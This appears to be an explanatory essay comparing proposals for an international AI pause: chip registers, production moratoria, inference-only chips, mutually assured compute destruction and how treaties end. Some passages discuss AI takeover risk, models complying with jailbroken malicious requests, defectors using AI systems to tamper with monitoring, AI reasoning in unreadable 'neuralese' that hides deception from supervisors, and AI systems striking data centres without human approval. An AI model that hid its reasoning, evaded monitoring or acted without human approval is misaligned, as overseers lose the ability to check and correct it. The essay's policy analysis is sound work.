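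The plan is also meant to prevent economic growth from upsetting the balance. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start (1.25^10), and the United States could easily crush China. Under the plan, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same time and rate, and everyone in the world could use the resulting systems.

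Forethought objects that this leaves China much stronger if the deal collapses. China would have nearly caught up in working chips and would have the same algorithms as everyone else. Even if both countries lost their data centres, China would keep those algorithms and, most likely, an up-to-date chip industry. Given China's industrial strength, Forethought finds it very plausible that China would end up dominant, probably under a single ruler with power over the whole world.

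The paper argues that the objection isn't decisive because Plan A lowers the risk of AI systems taking over by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. It favors versions of the plan that do more to preserve the present balance.

China might be reluctant to sign an agreement that kept the United States ahead. Astral Codex Ten says that one reason for China to sign is that it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman points out that Washington is least likely to accept the concessions that would attract China, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

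Anthropic wants the United States to have a large lead over China in AI. In May 2026 it argued that tighter export controls, along with measures against Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety but thinks they go best when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from these policies, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

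Anthropic's evidence is mostly about differences between countries. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This suggests that a Chinese lead would be less safe than an American one, but it doesn't show that American companies become more careful as their lead grows.

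Plan A and Forethought both regard a close race as dangerous. Plan A expects closeness to do little harm while the agreement prevents racing, whereas Forethought is considering what happens once the agreement no longer does. The danger therefore depends on how likely the agreement is to collapse, which Plan A itself reportedly puts at close to 50% over ten years, and on whether the parties would destroy the new chips.

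A deal could also share some technologies and withhold others. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. In this model, when the rewards for being ahead are high, the size of the leader's advantage determines whether the rivals can avoid a race. A similar pact on AI might give China medical or economic benefits from advanced systems without letting it match the American chip stock, but nobody has shown that China would accept this.

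Part of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a takeover by AI or a permanent world dictatorship would be worse, but better evidence could settle other parts. For example, researchers could check release records to see whether companies test their models for longer when their closest rival is far behind, which would suggest that leaders use a large margin to be careful. The historical evidence is discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026 while competing closely, so a close race doesn't rule out all caution.

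The value of a chip lead is also uncertain. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the United States in AI to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and copying from American models, and the export rules of November 2026 restrict some of that renting. If the gap between the best American and Chinese models grows towards a year or more as these routes close, chips matter a great deal, and letting China nearly catch up in compute would give up much of the American lead. If the gap stays at several months, Plan A's concession on chips would hurt the United States less than Forethought fears.

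## Agreement terms that keep the chip stock small or out of reach

A treaty can stop factories from adding to the chip stock, retire chips that already exist, or leave them running where a rival could disable them. The main proposals combine these approaches and differ most in how long a country that left the treaty would need before it could train large models again. Nobody has tried any of them, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

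| Design | New chips | Old chips | Time a departing country needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Continue under monitoring, with an optional yearly cap | Stay in use at monitored sites | Hours to weeks | Inspections and limits on research |
| Production moratorium | Stop | Wear out | Hours to weeks while old chips last, then as long as factories need to restart | No growth in the supply of AI services |
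| Hardwired pause | Continue, but only chips that can't train | Phased out | Some months, once the old chips are gone | New chip designs and models that stop improving |
| Plan A | Keep growing fast | Stay in use within a rival's reach | None, unless the rival acts | Loss of much of the economy if the rival acts |

### A register and monitored sites

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would first give each country 120 days to find every group of chips that together are faster than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared site and enter it in a register. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write off chips and then hide them. Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner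 of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger site and use it remotely.

The 16-chip line follows from the training limits. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where training is banned. A cluster below the line is too slow to be much use to a cheater working alone. But the line is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

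Inspectors would also follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries in the treaty could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. The rule for machines is stricter because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can add to the stock for much longer.

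The draft allows, but does not require, an Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips made each year. The council at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block a cap. Any cap would be set to allow the replacement of ageing chips and a modest expansion. With a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents and chips that last three to six years, replacement takes 8 to 17 million a year. Factories may be adding about 33 million in 2026, so a cap at replacement level would cut their output by between half and three quarters.

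The draft also bans research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, so a cap on the number of chips would limit their total computing power too.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips. A country with neither chips nor chip factories might need a decade or more to build them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against destroying the chips because they believe inspectors can track them and check how owners use them, and because people would lose the benefits of today's AI systems. Under their proposal, if inspectors can't tell what a site is being used for, its owner must switch it off and let them verify that it stays off.

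This leaves the whole stock in place on the day a government expels the inspectors. As a cheap precaution, inspectors could insist on slow network cables, because training with today's methods requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. A government that wanted to train would then first have to rewire its data centres, which might take days or weeks. The draft also allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues think these devices need another two to five years of development before they could withstand a competent state trying to cheat without getting caught.

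### Stopping production

A moratorium on making AI chips would be easier to verify than a limit on how people use them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new production looks considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, because a small number of factories make virtually all of the best chips. This advantage would disappear if somebody found a way to make AI chips without such factories, a possibility the paper calls speculative.

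The case for a moratorium also rests on governments' ability to physically control chips. Advanced chips are much harder to copy than algorithms because making them requires an enormous factory and machines from ASML. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues for a pause on AI itself and writes, "We can stop AI, but we need to target the chips." Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the advocacy group Evitable.

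How long a moratorium would delay AI progress depends heavily on when it starts. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress with a computer model called the AI Futures Model. One set of informal runs, using an unreleased version, estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive if developers' compute for experiments and training stopped growing. An automated coder is an AI system that can do all the programming in an AI company.

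| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Halting additions to the chip stock at the start of 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, but halting them two years later delays it by only about one. The later halt achieves less because developers keep the chips they already have, which by 2029 are most of what they need. As of December 2026, no treaty is in sight, so the nine-year delay can't be counted on.

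In the model, a halt in hardware also slows software, because research needs compute for experiments. Drawing on interviews and surveys, the forecasters assume that ten times the compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while 100 times as many programmers makes it only two or three times as productive. Compute has also been growing faster than the workforce, so by their rough calculation, growth in compute accounts for about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort. Without that growth, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. This roughly halves the speed of software progress over the 12 years after a halt in 2027. The lack of larger training runs brings the total slowdown to about fourfold.

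These dates depend on one forecaster's settings, and a production moratorium wouldn't match the runs exactly. The world's stock would shrink as chips wore out, which should slow progress further. But the largest developers use only about a fifth to a quarter of the world's running chips for research and internal work. Without a training limit, they could outbid other users and expand that share four- or fivefold. At the recent growth rate of about threefold a year, that would take between one and two years, during which a moratorium would hardly slow them.

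Better algorithms also make inspection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third every year. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip line at the same rate, to about five H100s after one year and to less than one after three. They would then be searching for single chips. If a hardware halt cut the pace of algorithmic progress in half, the line would fall to one chip after about five years.

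A moratorium also requires a census of existing chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are replying to some critics of the MIRI draft, who say that tracking new chips is enough because they will soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues' argument is even stronger after a moratorium, because the old chips are the only ones. If a fifth of them dropped out of use each year, about 5 million of an original 50 million H100-equivalents would remain after ten years, six times the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre.

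A moratorium would have a very large economic cost because it would end much of the spending on AI chips and data centres. Scientists who use the same chips for weather models or drug research would have to rely on an ageing supply. Scher and colleagues describe a ban on production as a fallback in case inspectors can't track new chips or prevent smuggling, because it would also prevent all the harmless work those chips could do.

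### Chips that can run models but not train them

A plan known as the hardwired pause tries to avoid most of that cost. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published it as a working paper in early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. People could keep using existing AI systems, and more of them each year, while training stopped for about ten years.

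Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* is an interview with two of the authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Holliday explains that an inference-only chip restricts operations that training requires. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction and the model's internal numbers stay the same. During training, the chip must also measure the error in the answer, work backwards to find how each of those numbers should change, and store the new values.

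The strictest kind of inference-only chip makes the last step impossible because the model's weights are built into the circuits. Such chips already exist. Turing Post reported in early 2026 that Taalas, a start-up that turns a specific model into hardware, had raised $169 million. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), whose authors include engineers at the Chinese chip company Cambricon, proposes a similar design to reduce the energy used by inference. These chips have had limited commercial appeal because a new model soon replaces the one built into them, a drawback that a pause on new models would remove.

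Less strict designs would run any model from an approved list. If the pause collapses, a chip with one old model built in adds almost nothing to the compute overhang, because it can neither train a better model nor run one. A more flexible chip could run a new model trained elsewhere, including as an automated researcher, if its owner defeated the restriction to approved models.

Flexible inference-only chips could also help with some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, so a cheater could run them on these chips and use a much smaller number of old chips to update the model. A chip with a fixed model would be little help, because the model changes during training.

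A law could also limit ordinary chips to inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that the United States could temporarily require AI companies to devote all their compute to inference. This would be much faster to introduce than new hardware, but Congress could repeal the law in a day, and the companies would still have every chip they needed to resume training.

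Replacing the old chips with inference-only ones would probably take at least three years. Suppose the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents when production of training-capable chips stops, and inference-only chips need two years to reach full production. If the old stock shrinks by 20% a year, 32 million will be left by then. Factories able to make 33 million H100-equivalents a year could replace those in about one more year. Replacement would take longer if factories were slow to convert, and less time if the new chips were much better at inference, because fewer would be needed. Until the new chips arrived, AI services would have to run on a shrinking stock, although chips freed from training could make up part of the loss.

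During those years the pause would depend on the same registers and inspections as the MIRI draft. Fithian is fairly confident in them because companies deduct expensive equipment from their taxes, so nearly every large purchase leaves records. Fithian also says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to disguise as something else. Fithian's claim that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI looks doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10%.

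The scale of a frontier run is less reassuring given how many chips inspectors might miss. Plan A estimates that 1.5% of the world's stock could escape the register. That is about three times Fithian's minimum, even if each of the chips that trained Astra was worth 2.5 H100s. A cheat would still have to gather or connect the missed chips without attracting attention, which is the harder part.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the working paper, also explain the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They say a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They expect much of the enforcement to come through the concentrated supply chain. Each of ASML's most advanced machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss.

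*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the English version published in Mint, is more open about the plan's weaknesses. It acknowledges that a pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips. It also warns that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists, since no newcomer could train a rival. For scientists who need training-capable chips, it suggests internationally governed "preserves" where researchers would declare their work openly.

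The hardwired pause may also be easier to reverse than its name suggests. Making inference-only chips would still require advanced logic factories, so many of them would stay open. If one went back to making an old training-capable design, the first chips might appear within months. Stocks could then grow quickly, since an industry that makes 33 million H100-equivalents a year produces 2.75 million a month, more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2. But most of this production is outside the United States and China, so neither country could easily redirect it without other governments noticing.

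Holliday says the group studied only a pause that both countries want if each can verify the other's compliance. The United States could pause alone for a while, and controls on machines and materials could slow a country that refused to join, but Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A instead lets chips accumulate faster than ever and tries to ensure that a country that breaks the deal will lose them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that relies on the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking AI dominance.

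In the arrangement Forethought describes, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada, within American reach. The chips keep running only if they receive regular encrypted messages from the rival country. If China detects an American breach, it stops sending the messages, which shuts down the American chips, and it can also bomb them. Each country also puts its chip factories and robots in special zones that the other can destroy.

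Cutting off the messages is the gentler response, because it leaves the hardware intact and could be undone after a false alarm, but it depends on technology that doesn't yet exist in a secure form. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for such devices, assuming a country that fears getting caught. A country in open breakout no longer has that fear and could use all its resources to attack the devices, so they would have to be even tougher.

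Forethought doubts that a victim would notice a breach soon enough. With a very large chip stock, an intelligence explosion might be over, or well under way, within days. The defector could also copy its improved models and methods to a safe place before it was bombed, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. It might first tamper with the monitoring system, with help from millions of AI systems as capable as human experts. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. But people trying to strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses, so the rule would be hard to write.

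After detecting the breach, the victim would need to act quickly. The defector might prevent this by disrupting the victim's armed forces, flying in troops to protect its own data centres, or secretly disabling the shutdown devices in advance. A ban on any military presence near a country's own data centres would help, but the United States could then not defend some of its most valuable assets against China, and vice versa.

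Forethought worries most about whether the victim of a violation would choose to destroy the violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. The same caution would weaken the threat to destroy data centres. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones. China could avoid that certain loss by joining the race instead. A president who doubted the danger of AI, or needed a few days to think, could also make the threat worthless.

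An invented example shows how likely the victim must think catastrophe is before it prefers destruction to racing. Suppose China values a race that ends well at 8, survival with its data centres destroyed at 4, and an AI catastrophe at 0. Racing is then worth 8 multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so China prefers destruction only if it thinks a race is more than 50% likely to end in catastrophe. Now suppose it must sacrifice its factories and robots too, because the defector could otherwise rebuild quickly. If that leaves China with 2 instead of 4, the risk has to exceed 75%. As the two economies grow more dependent on AI during the pause, carrying out the threat would do them more harm, so the threat becomes harder to believe.

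Domestic politics would make this worse. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already got the US government to lift export controls on some of its chips, and it expects far stronger opposition to destroying most of the physical economy. It also raises the possibility of reliable AI systems that would bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a single false alarm could then destroy much of two economies.

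The AI Futures Project knew before it published Plan A that a growing stock would be a problem, and its main answer is mutual destruction. It argues against dismantling the chip industry instead, because secret projects would then matter more. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would matter little beside Plan A's enormous legal stock, but if everyone else had given up their chips, it might be the most powerful site in the world, and after some years of better algorithms it could be close to automating AI research. One of the plan's authors nevertheless accepts that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, and is unsure which is safer.

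### More chips or better algorithms

These designs differ partly because they rest on different views of how AI should improve, if at all, while an agreement lasts. Plan A restrains new algorithms and relies mainly on more compute. Forethought leans towards banning new chips and chip factories at first and letting algorithms improve slowly. The MIRI draft restricts both compute and algorithms, because progress in either could eventually produce superintelligence.

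The argument for more compute is that it may produce AI systems whose reasoning people can inspect. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a supervisor can check it for signs of deception, although this text may not fully match how the model reached its answer. With enough chips, developers could build very capable systems by enlarging such models. More efficient algorithms might let a smaller model do the same work by reasoning in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't read. Forethought, which disagrees with Plan A about the order of steps, calls this advantage of more compute "a big deal".

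Compute is also harder to steal than a better algorithm, which a spy can carry to a secret project in a few files. Forethought thinks developers could reduce this risk with better security, methods that work only on a very large scale, and software designed to run well only on legal projects' chips.

Forethought argues for freezing hardware first because that decision is easier to reverse. If developers improve algorithms and then find they can't make neuralese systems safe, governments can allow more chips and return to readable models, though building the chips takes time. If governments let the stock grow and then find they can't detect breaches or destroy data centres fast enough, they have to persuade owners to give up hardware worth trillions of dollars, which people will resist much more strongly than a limit on chips that didn't exist yet.

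This argument is persuasive about chips but overlooks that a government can scrap a chip, while nobody can withdraw a published method. Starting with software therefore closes off some options too. Plan A has a similar weakness, because companies must publish even the methods they are not allowed to use. Only a ban on research, as in the MIRI draft, would prevent dangerous methods from accumulating, and Scher and colleagues expect such a ban to be controversial.

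Much of the choice therefore depends on how likely the agreement is to survive. If it is very likely to last, readable AI systems are a strong reason to prefer more compute. If it has a roughly even chance of collapsing, as Plan A reportedly estimates, the larger chip stock left behind is a serious drawback. Forethought makes an exception for people who are already almost certain that AI would destroy humanity without a deal, because in their view a faster intelligence explosion after a collapse can't make the outcome much worse.

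### How an agreement should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer to find out how a limit on AI might end. None of these treaties defines the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could lapse. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke prefers gradual increases in the training limit to a single expiry date. How gradual they could be depends on the number of chips. By the end of 2026, all the chips in the United States could in principle perform a 100-day run of about 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude above the MIRI limit. If the limit then rose tenfold each year and the stock stayed the same, developers could use the full capacity of their chips after five years. If the stock also tripled each year, it would take almost ten.

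Whether a slow exit is safer depends on how steeply risk rises with the speed of progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses for 12 months while its compute keeps growing, so it can partly catch up later. If the pause begins at the start of the model's period of rapid progress, it adds 0.028 to a measure of accumulated risk while the laboratory waits and reduces the risk accumulated afterwards by 0.201. A pause that starts after about month 13 adds more risk than it removes, because the laboratory is then waiting with a more dangerous system. These results assume that doubling the speed of progress doubles the risk per month. If risk rises more steeply, a rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit of even an early pause, which would strengthen the case for raising the limit in steps.

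A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke rates it poorly as a guide to whether AI has become safe. Developers can prepare for the end, and everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to lobby. Developers could also time their chip purchases to the date. Chips become cheaper each year, so the best time to buy is shortly before expiry, and the stock might grow fastest then, when the agreement is weakest.

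Conditions based on safety would be more accurate but harder to agree on. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Governments might still disagree with the experts about which risks matter most. Requiring a period without serious AI incidents seems simpler, but somebody who wanted the limit to stay could stage an incident. Such a period would also be weak evidence about the safety of more powerful systems that nobody had yet been allowed to build.

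In July 2026, Finke recommended imposing the limit immediately and settling the conditions for raising it later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke based the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before committing to specific cuts. But the limit would come first here, since AI moves too fast to leave unrestricted while experts deliberate.

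A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, because such clauses have caused serious disputes under other treaties. For example, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

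The four months' notice would work differently between members with large stocks, because a country that already had data centres full of training-capable chips wouldn't need to build anything. It could prepare its software during the notice period and train at full scale the day after the period ended. Finke's plan also sets no limit on the stock. Even if production stayed at its 2026 level, the stock would be about 2.6 times larger by the end of the five years, after allowing for wear.

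Governments could reduce the jump in training compute by lifting the cap on chip production last. If they raised the training limit in steps while production stayed capped, developers could never use more than the chips that already existed, even if one country abandoned the schedule. If they lifted the production cap first, the chip stock would grow ahead of the training limit, and each year of delay would make an early collapse of the agreement more dangerous.
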